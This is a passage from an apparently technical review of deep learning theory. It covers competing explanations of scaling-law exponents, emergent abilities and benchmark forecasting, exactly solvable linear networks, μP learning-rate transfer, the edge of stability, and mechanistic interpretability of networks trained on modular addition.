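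Their evidence from real language models is weaker. They took 10,000 tokens that a 19-million-parameter model predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. On a logarithmic plot, the group sizes should have fallen with a slope of about −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

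This test is loose, because two very different size exponents would pass it. The expected slope comes from an exponent of 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured in the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes. The Chinchilla refit gives an exponent of 0.35, which would imply a slope of −1.35, also within the uncertainty. Much of the difference between the two exponents may come from the floor, E, since Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving it out of a fit can shrink the exponent by more than half.

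The predicted relation between the exponents also fits poorly. A size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the refit gives 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, similarly reports that the quanta model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports part of the theory by deriving the power law over subtasks from a simple model of how data points cluster. But it also suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, which would make sudden jumps less common.

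### Crowded representations

The power law could instead come from the way networks store information. A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and an unknown number of concepts, as vectors with at most a few thousand entries, which is too few for all the vectors to be at right angles to one another. The vectors therefore overlap, and activating one also slightly activates others. This arrangement is called superposition.

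Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list. A training setting let them control how crowded the representation became. With little crowding, the network behaved much as in the quanta picture. It kept only the most common features, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

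Under heavy crowding, the network kept every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between their vectors. When many vectors spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the square of a typical overlap is about 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues got this result with three very different distributions of feature frequency. The result fails only if a few features are vastly more common than the others.

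Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models. The squared overlaps between the vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 for Chinchilla. Both exponents are close to 1, but larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, so the measurement does not isolate the effect of width. The theory also does not cover how the loss changes with dataset size, which they did not study.

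Its most useful feature is that anyone with a model's weights can check the proposed cause directly by measuring the overlaps, whereas nobody has an equally direct way to count quanta.

### Calculating the exponent from text

Until recently, theorists could say what kind of property determined the exponent but could not calculate its value for a real body of text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for the data exponent b, using two measurements. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, described as n^−β. The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as the model sees more of the preceding text, described as n^−γ.

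The argument then takes three steps:

1. In a dataset of D tokens, random noise in any estimated correlation is about 1/√D. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation at that distance is stronger than the noise.
2. Setting n^−β equal to 1/√D shows that the usable stretch of context grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. Putting that length into n^−γ shows that the loss above the floor falls as D^(−γ/(2β)), so b = γ/(2β).

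For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives b ≈ 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives b ≈ 0.141. When they trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text, the loss fell at about the predicted rates. They had not adjusted any constant to fit these curves.

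Almost every long stretch of text occurs only once, so no dataset is large enough to estimate γ by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated it from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text rather than of the model. Scale is a more serious limit, because the models in these experiments learned to use a few tens of tokens of context, while current commercial models accept more than 100,000. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within its reach, which might not hold for much longer documents.

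### Whether the data matters at all

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that the exponents are the same for almost any text and the data affects only the coefficients, such as A and B. The loss falls as 1/width because of superposition, and as 1/depth because the layers make similar corrections whose errors average out. If designers choose the best shape for each model size, these two effects combine to give a = 1/3.

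The data exponent is also 1/3 in their account, but for a different reason. As a model's predictions become more confident, the formula that turns its scores into probabilities produces smaller and smaller gradients, and the loss falls as the cube root of training time. Large models usually see each piece of text about once, so more training time also means more data. Progress may therefore depend more on the number of training steps than on the supply of new text, in which case companies could reuse good data. The account also implies that the loss above the floor falls only as the sixth root of computing power, so halving that loss would take 64 times as much computing power.

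| Explanation | Size exponent a | Data exponent b | Effect of changing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum (Bahri and colleagues) | set by the spectrum | equal to a | changes both |
| Quanta (Michaud and colleagues) | α | α/(α+1), always below a | changes both |
| Crowding (Liu and colleagues) | from a loss of 1/width | no prediction | almost none |
| Text statistics (Cagnetta and colleagues) | no prediction | γ/(2β) | changes b by a calculable amount |
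| Fixed exponents (Liu and Gore) | 1/3 | 1/3 | none |

The exponents in the Chinchilla refit, 0.348 and 0.366, are close to the 1/3 that Liu and Gore predict. They are also compatible with the spectrum theory, which requires only that the two be equal. The refit seems to count against the much lower values that Cagnetta and colleagues calculated, but those were for other texts, whose statistics may differ from those of Chinchilla's training data. Liu and Gore suggest that their account and Cagnetta's could both be right, at different stages of training. Early on, when predictions are still vague, the data would set the exponent. Later, the loss would fall more steeply, with an exponent approaching 1/3.

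More measurements of existing models probably won't settle this. The decisive experiment is to change the text and see whether the exponents change. Barkeshli and colleagues have come closest, by training small transformers on random walks, in which each "token" is a point in a network of about 8,000 points and the next token is a randomly chosen neighbour. They built the network to contain no power laws, yet the loss still followed one, so a power law in the loss does not require power laws in the data. This is less surprising than it seems, because just counting how often one point follows another would give an error proportional to 1/D, where D is the amount of training data, and that is already a power law.

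They also trained two-layer transformers on web text and on progressively simpler imitations of it. The data exponent stayed at about 0.5 throughout, while the size exponent changed steadily with the complexity of the text. None of the explanations in the table predicts that combination. Two-layer models may be too small for the theories to apply.

### Why the loss does not reveal the abilities

Even a perfect theory of the exponents would cover only the average loss, and most abilities contribute very little to that average. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 10% to 99%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.00002. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters would lower the loss by more than 700 times as much.

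Small differences in loss can also accompany large differences in performance. The refitted formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.000, just 0.026 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven points higher than Gopher. The formula could not have predicted that gap in scores from the difference in loss.

Michaud and colleagues recount that Wei and colleagues documented several "emergent" abilities in 2022, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. As models get larger, their scores stay near zero or chance level and then climb steeply. If this reflects a sudden change inside the model, developers could train a slightly larger model and get a dangerous ability without warning.

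Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps could be an artefact of the scoring rule. Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is that probability to the power of ten:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
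|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount in each row, but the exact-match score barely moves at first and then jumps from 11% to 60%. The model improves steadily, though someone who looked only at the right-hand column might conclude that it had suddenly learned the task.

The jump still matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the exact-match score is the relevant measure for someone who needs working code. The argument is about what happened inside the model and whether anyone could have predicted the jump. If accuracy per token improves steadily, researchers can extrapolate it and work out the exact-match score from there.

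### Which jumps survive

The scoring rule cannot explain a jump that also appears in a graded measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The 500-task experiment passes this check because the loss itself dropped sharply on each task. Grokking, in which a small network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after it has memorised its training data, also passes. *Science of Deep Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, reports further evidence from small models trained on arithmetic and code-breaking tasks, in which new abilities appeared along with recognisable structures in the weights and activations.

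All of these are small models trained on artificial tasks. To find out whether the same thing happens in language models, Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. On a few, it fell abruptly at a single size, as it should if predicting that token depends on one skill. But they had only one training run per size, and they acknowledge that the abrupt drops could be noise. With several runs per size, they could have checked whether the average loss also dropped abruptly.

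The case for sudden change is therefore good for particular mechanisms in small networks, but much weaker for the broad abilities that made emergence famous. A task such as answering exam questions presumably draws on many skills. If a model acquires them at different sizes, its score will rise gradually even if it learns each one suddenly. If it acquires them at similar sizes, the score will jump.

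### Forecasting benchmark scores

Most researchers who try to forecast abilities consider the average loss too crude and look for a better quantity to extrapolate. The usual method has two stages. In the version described in *Signal and Noise* (2025), researchers first train a series of small models, with perhaps 190 million to 1 billion parameters, and use them to predict a larger model's loss on the benchmark's own questions. They then convert that predicted loss into an accuracy. The error is the gap between the forecast and the true score, divided by the true score, so a forecast of 57% for a model that scores 60% has an error of 5%.

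Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether the middle step was necessary. In June, *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) called it uncertain whether scaling laws could predict accuracy directly. In December, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposed a formula that predicts accuracy directly from training computation, and reported that scores on several popular benchmarks followed it. The formula also allows for different ratios of tokens to parameters.

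The same paper includes a formula for coding tasks on which the model gets many attempts. Repeated attempts help with forecasting because they can reveal an ability before it shows up in an ordinary score. If attempts were independent, a model that solved a problem 1% of the time would have about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, while a single attempt would almost always fail and make the ability look absent.

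*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports the most impressive error rate. Its method, rBridge, used small models to predict how well a larger one would do on mathematics, science and general reasoning questions after training on a different dataset. The errors were between 0% and 1.5%, apart from one outlier, and rBridge ranked the datasets correctly on all five benchmarks. This is already useful to a company choosing between datasets, but the outlier matters more than the typical error to someone worried about dangerous abilities, because a single bad forecast could mean missing the danger.

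These forecasts concern pretraining, and reinforcement learning can raise scores considerably afterwards. They are also extrapolations, which can be made without knowing why the model can do the task. Michaud and colleagues suggest basing forecasts on an explanation instead. If researchers could estimate how often a skill helps predict the training text, they could work out roughly how large a model must be to learn it. That would require reliably identifying skills and counting their uses, and Michaud and colleagues describe their own method as neither very principled nor scalable.

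## Networks whose training can be solved on paper

For one very simple kind of network, researchers have a list of the skills it will acquire and a law for how each skill grows, and they can write the whole course of training as a formula. Nobody has such a list or law for a language model.

The network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a second matrix W₂, so its output is W₂W₁x. It is linear because it omits the nonlinear function that an ordinary network applies between the two multiplications, so a single matrix could compute anything it computes. Its training is still complicated, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the current values of the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found a way to solve the training dynamics in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

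### Why strong patterns come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, gives an example. The network receives the name of an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to output the item's properties, such as moving, flying or having petals. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix algebra technique, splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength s. One pattern distinguishes animals from plants. Weaker ones distinguish the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower.

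Suppose that the network carries one pattern through a weight p in the first layer and a weight q in the second. It then reproduces the pattern with strength a = pq, and the error is proportional to (s − a)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives:

τ dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ dq/dt = p(s − a)

Here τ is a unit of time, which is longer when the learning rate is smaller. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If both weights start small and equal, p² and q² both equal a, so:

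τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor 2a appears because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both weights change slowly when both are tiny. Growth is therefore slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the error shrinks. While a is small, it grows roughly exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so a stronger pattern starts its fast growth sooner.

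Solving the equation gives the time a pattern takes to grow from a₀ to a:

t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

Starting from 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes about 1.0τ (τ/8 × ln 3591) to reach 3.6, which is 90% of its final value. A pattern of strength 1 takes about 3.4τ (τ/2 × ln 891) to reach 90%. When the strong pattern reaches 90%, the weak one is at only 7%.

| Time to reach 90% | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
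|---|---|---|
| Two layers, starting at 0.01 | 1.0τ | 3.4τ |
| Two layers, starting at 0.000001 | 2.2τ | 8.0τ |
| One layer, starting at 0.01 | 2.3τ | 2.3τ |

In a network with a single layer, the growth law is τ da/dt = s − a, and both patterns take the same time to learn. The order of learning therefore depends on having two layers as well as on the data. With two layers, a smaller starting value of a lengthens the wait before the rise but hardly changes how long the rise takes, so the rise looks more sudden. Smooth, gradual training thus produces an abrupt improvement with a known cause.

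The solution also predicts a temporary mistake. Once the network can distinguish animals from plants, but not yet birds from fish, its output for "salmon can fly" rises because canaries can fly, and later falls back. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, and they prove that a one-layer network never makes this mistake.

The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs, tiny training steps and starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with each other. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks from small random weights on 32 artificial items with 1,000 properties each. The formula was a good approximation. It also roughly matched a nonlinear network trained on the same data, though they warn that this probably depends on the task.

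### Lazy and rich training

Theorists can also simplify nonlinear networks by letting the width, the number of neurons in each layer, grow towards infinity. They can then describe the neurons statistically as a population rather than individually. Simon and colleagues explain that the network approaches one of two very different limits, depending on the size of the starting weights.

The usual choice makes the starting weights proportional to 1/√width, because a sum of n random terms grows as √n. In the limit, each weight then hardly moves during training. There are so many weights that the output still changes a great deal, but the network stays close to a first-order approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

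f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient in this formula never changes, so it acts as a fixed set of features, and training only sets the weight on each one. Researchers call this lazy training. It is linear regression, which mathematicians can solve completely, and they can also calculate how well the trained network will do on new data.

In rich training, the internal features do change. One way to produce rich training is to make the last layer's starting weights proportional to 1/width instead. The output then starts near zero, and the weights have to move much further to fit the data.

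The two-weight example shows both kinds. To bring a from 0.01 to 1, p and q must each grow tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. If they instead start at 10, so that a = 100, and the target is 101, each weight needs to grow by only 0.5%. The factor 2a is then nearly constant, and the S-shaped curve disappears.

Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment that shows the difference in a nonlinear network. A "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" with three. When the student's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. When the output was multiplied by 30, the weights stayed almost where they began. The loss fell in both cases, so it does not show that only the first student learned the teacher's structure.

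The lazy limit is easier to solve, but it leaves out feature learning and often overestimates how much data a real network needs. It may still describe fine-tuning fairly well, since some recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning is close to lazy.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The analysis of wide networks led to a method that engineers can use. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and trying many values on a large model is too expensive. In one image test in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width went from 256 to 8,192.

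They trace the problem to an imbalance between layers, which shows up even in a linear network with one input, x, and one output, (V·U)x, where U and V are lists of n weights. Under the usual scheme, the entries of U start at around 1 and those of V at around 1/√n. One training step adds a multiple of U to V, which adds a multiple of U·U to the output. Since U·U is about n, a single step changes the output of a wide network far too much. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would fix this, but other layers, such as the one that stores the token vectors, would then learn hardly anything.

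Maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each type of layer its own rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. In the example, it starts V at around 1/n, divides V's learning rate by n, and multiplies U's by n. Every term in the update then stays the same size at any width. In general, μP aims for each layer to change the activations as much as possible without making them blow up, which puts the network in the rich regime. For transformers, μP also divides attention scores by d instead of √d, because queries and keys become correlated during training.

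Yang and colleagues tested this on the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They tuned the settings on a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters, and copied them to the large one. The tuning used 7% as much computing power as the large model's pretraining. The resulting model had a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks overall as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. On one test of predicting a passage's last word after seeing several examples, it scored 74.7%, below the rerun's 77.1%.

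This comparison was flawed because the rerun mistakenly used a different type of attention, and the new model used more precise arithmetic because it kept diverging without it. A smaller experiment on translation is better evidence because it repeated the whole search 25 times, with the same computing budget for both methods. Tuning a quarter-width model gave a median score of 35.33, and tuning the full model directly gave 35.00. Copying settings from the small model without μP made training diverge.

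It is less clear why this works so well. The best learning rate must settle at a size where the model still performs much worse than the large one, since otherwise the large one would be unnecessary. The existence of an infinite-width limit does not imply that the learning rate settles before performance does. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across width, which covers only linear networks.

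The usual explanation of why μP works may also be partly wrong. Kosson and others found that in practical training, μP's assumptions about how weights and activations line up hold only briefly at the start, according to *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026). For most of the run, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, keeps the updates in proportion. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) measured the alignment in one type of transformer and changed μP's rule to match. For a model 16 times wider, μP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by 16. Their version divides it by 8, and the learning rate transferred somewhat better.

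### Deeper networks

Extending the method to depth took longer. In a transformer with L layers, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and theorists multiply that output by L^−α to stop the total from growing with depth. At the start of training, the layers' contributions are random and independent, so their sum grows as about √L and α = 1/2 is enough. An influential 2023 analysis favoured that value and concluded that settings could not truly transfer across depth.

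Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Don't be lazy* that when α = 1, the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 layers to 128. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting token vectors, their method, CompleteP, reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation at the best ratio of width to depth. In narrow models with 179 layers, it saved 34.4%.

Their explanation is based on lazy training. If a layer contains two weights in sequence, p and q, then changing both changes their product by qΔp + pΔq + ΔpΔq. The linear approximation includes the first two terms and leaves out the third. With α = 1/2, the weight changes have to shrink as 1/√L to keep training stable, so in a network 100 times deeper, the third term is a tenth as large relative to the first two. Each layer therefore becomes lazier as the network gets deeper. With α = 1, the proportions of the three terms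 don't change with depth.

Work in 2026 has mostly supported this choice. In *GQA-μP* (2026), Chickering, Wang and colleagues derived the same depth rules without appealing to laziness. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) derived inverse-depth scaling from limits on how fast the loss and its gradient can change, and found that the same learning rate was best for GPT-2 models from 2 to 128 layers. Pot and colleagues extended the rule to Scion, one of a newer family of optimisers that adjust whole weight matrices at once. Shigida and colleagues consider transfer at α = 1 uncontested, but note that researchers still disagree about smaller values.

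The learning rate needs a separate correction for training length. Shigida and colleagues found that the best rate is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of training tokens, so training on eight times as much text halves it. They got this rule from measurements, not from the theory of wide networks.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate also affects the path that training takes. On a valley-shaped loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If η is 0.01 and S is 150, this factor is −0.5, so x crosses to the other side of the valley at each step but halves its distance from the bottom. If S is 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than 100 times as far from the bottom as it began. In general, x moves away from the bottom when S is greater than 2/η, which is 200 here.

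In a network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) computed each gradient from the entire training set and found that the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above it. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run, although textbook theory suggests that training works only if the sharpness stays below 2/η.

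They also cut the learning rate after a network had settled at a sharpness of 200, which moved the boundary to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new boundary. A small enough learning rate can keep the sharpness below the boundary throughout training, but training is then slow. In one experiment, it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

Damian and others later explained why training does not diverge, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on their argument. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights swing back and forth along the sharpest direction u. At a distance x from the middle of the swing, the gradient is approximately:

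∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term changes sign with x, so it averages out over a swing, but the last term doesn't average out because x² is always positive. The last term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and the push gets stronger as the swing grows. The sharpness then drops below the boundary, the swing shrinks and the sharpness can start rising again.

Cohen and colleagues turned this into an equation for the average path, leaving out the swings. The loss falls steadily along that path. The equation accurately predicted smoothed loss curves for several practical architectures, both under gradient descent and under RMSProp, a simpler relative of the optimiser most language models use. This is a strong test because the predictions are numerical and cover long stretches of training.

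The theory does not explain why sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues note that researchers have proved this rise for deep linear networks but not for realistic ones. The theory also assumes gradients computed on the full dataset, whereas language models train on small random batches, for which sharpness does not settle at 2/η. The formula for the boundary may also need revision, because *The Road Taken* (2026) compared families of optimisers and found a systematic deviation that existing formulations do not account for.

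### Controlling the course of training

In full-dataset training, the learning rate sets a ceiling on the sharpness, and the sharpness then stays at that ceiling as training continues. μP keeps the size of each layer's updates within bounds as a model grows. Both give engineers control over the training process, but engineers can't learn from either how to make a model better at chemistry or less inclined to lie.

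The course of training affects what a network learns. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) reports that the push towards lower sharpness works against the training examples whose loss would fall as sharpness rose. But these examples are defined by their gradients, and as a group they need not correspond to anything we would call a skill.

In the canary and oak example, we can use the theory to identify each distinction and predict when the network will learn it. This works because matrix algebra can extract the patterns from the data before training starts, and because gradient descent on this network has only one stable outcome, the best fit to those patterns. But for language, nobody knows how to split a body of text into patterns whose strengths would predict when a transformer learns to add or translate, and a nonlinear network can often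 reach the same answers by several different algorithms. Simon and colleagues describe solvable models that include nonlinearity, some with a form of attention, but each captures only part of what real networks do. We can learn very little about content from the successful rules for large models, since μP, for example, would prescribe the same scaling with width if the training text consisted entirely of chess games.

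## Modular addition: a small network explained almost completely

Researchers have recovered the algorithm that one small nonlinear network learned, and they have tracked how it developed throughout training. The network learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks work this way with a modulus of 12. With a modulus of 113, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

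In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of arithmetic and similar operations, including modular addition. In some cases, a network fitted its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on the rest, and learned to solve the rest only after much more training. They called this delayed learning grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set out to explain it by reverse-engineering such a network, a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, using weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The network memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data. It kept failing on the other pairs until around pass 10,000, when its accuracy on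 them climbed to nearly 100%.

### Addition as rotation

The trained network places the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number n sits at an angle of 2πkn/113, so each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. The network could have used 56 different frequencies, but it relied on only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them, it does the following:

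1. The embedding matrix, which looks up a vector for each token, turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For the cosine, they use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, the output matrices compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the right answer.

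The network then adds up the results for the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

At frequency 14, each number n is 14n steps around a circle of 113 equal steps. The number 50 is therefore 700 steps from the start, which is six full turns and 22 steps, or an angle of 70.1°. The number 80 is at 103 steps after its full turns, or 328.1°. Adding the two angles gives one full turn and 12 steps, or 38.2°. That is also the angle for 17, which is 50 + 80 modulo 113, since 14 × 17 = 238 steps is two full turns plus 12 steps.

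One frequency is not enough, because 25 is only one step away from 17 on this circle and scores almost as well. The other frequencies separate them. If all five had equal weight, some of the scores would be:

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
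| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, which tie. The number 18, which is next to the correct answer, scores very low, so the network's near misses differ from those a person would make.

### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the network's output scores increased the loss significantly. When they blocked all the directions through which the neurons pass on the five frequencies, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers.

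Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the network's loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise, at least for this task. Together, these experiments show that the network needs the five frequencies and nothing else.

The explanation also covers most of the detail. A sum of five cosine terms, each with one fitted coefficient, accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores across all pairs and all candidate answers. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

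Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They proved that in a simpler two-layer network, frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that happens to start strongest and best aligned between the layers grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron.

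### Progress that the accuracy does not show

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far the circuit had developed at earlier stages of training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

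Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs, and removing the key frequencies made little difference. From then until pass 9,400, ordinary training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was building the circuit, though it still did badly on new pairs. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the memorised solution, which had been interfering with its answers to new pairs, and test loss dropped suddenly.

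The sudden jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual process. For thousands of passes, someone who watched only the test results would have seen no sign that the jump was coming.

These measures are harder to use as a warning. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. For modular addition, researchers can avoid this by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and recording the largest effect. But they still need to know that the network will use frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues had no theory of when the jump would come.

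### Clocks and pizzas

The method Nanda and colleagues found became known as the clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a similar network seemed to use a different algorithm. Using a modulus of 59, they compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed, so that its attention heads could not multiply the two inputs together.

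The second network also places numbers on circles, but it then takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of the line depends only on a + b. The possible lines divide the disc into slices, like a pizza, and the network finds the answer by working out which slice contains the midpoint. For modulus p, the score for answer c becomes:

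|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is a weakness, because it shrinks towards zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, so that their midpoint is near the centre. With a modulus of 113, 50 and 58 are almost opposite each other at frequency 35, where the factor is only 0.07. At frequency 14 they are next to each other and the factor is nearly 1, so a network with several circles can compensate when the factor is small on one of them.

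Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Small changes to the network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used shapes other than circles.

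This finding was discouraging for anyone who hoped that an explanation of one network would apply to others. If networks with nearly the same design learn different algorithms for such a simple task, large models might contain many unrelated algorithms for each task they perform.

### One algorithm or two?

Later work has made the clock and pizza algorithms look less distinct. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with fixed attention and found that the clock formula fitted its complete output better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Most of the network's neurons also responded weakly at twice their main frequency, which strengthened the answer exactly when the pizza formula's factor was small.

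In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then grouped all the neurons that shared a frequency and examined each group as a whole. In the first layer, supposed clock networks had the same disc of midpoints as supposed pizza networks. One of the supposed clock networks was a trained network from Zhong and colleagues' own collection. They conclude that the pure clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

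*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, for example, the remainders of a number from 0 to 90 after division by 7 and by 13 determine the number. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets. The network does something similar but approximate. In the earlier example, frequency 14 favours 17, 25, 33 and a few others, and the other frequencies rule out all but 17.

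McCracken and colleagues showed that, if this description is right, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. They counted the frequencies in trained networks of several designs, and the counts closely matched this prediction.

Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. Their general description transfers well between networks, but a list of one network's frequencies and neurons doesn't transfer to another, even if only their random starting weights differed. Someone who wants to edit or monitor a particular network may need that more detailed description.

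It is less clear how networks perform other operations of the same mathematical type, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) presented the trigonometric method as a special case of one algorithm for all of them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiments for shuffles of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that both explanations left out much of the networks' internal structure. The three explanations differ even though the networks were very small, which suggests that convincing plots and ablations are not enough to establish what a network does.

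### Scoring an explanation with a proof

A stricter approach turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and prove that the program is correct for any weights. They judge the result by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation the program used.

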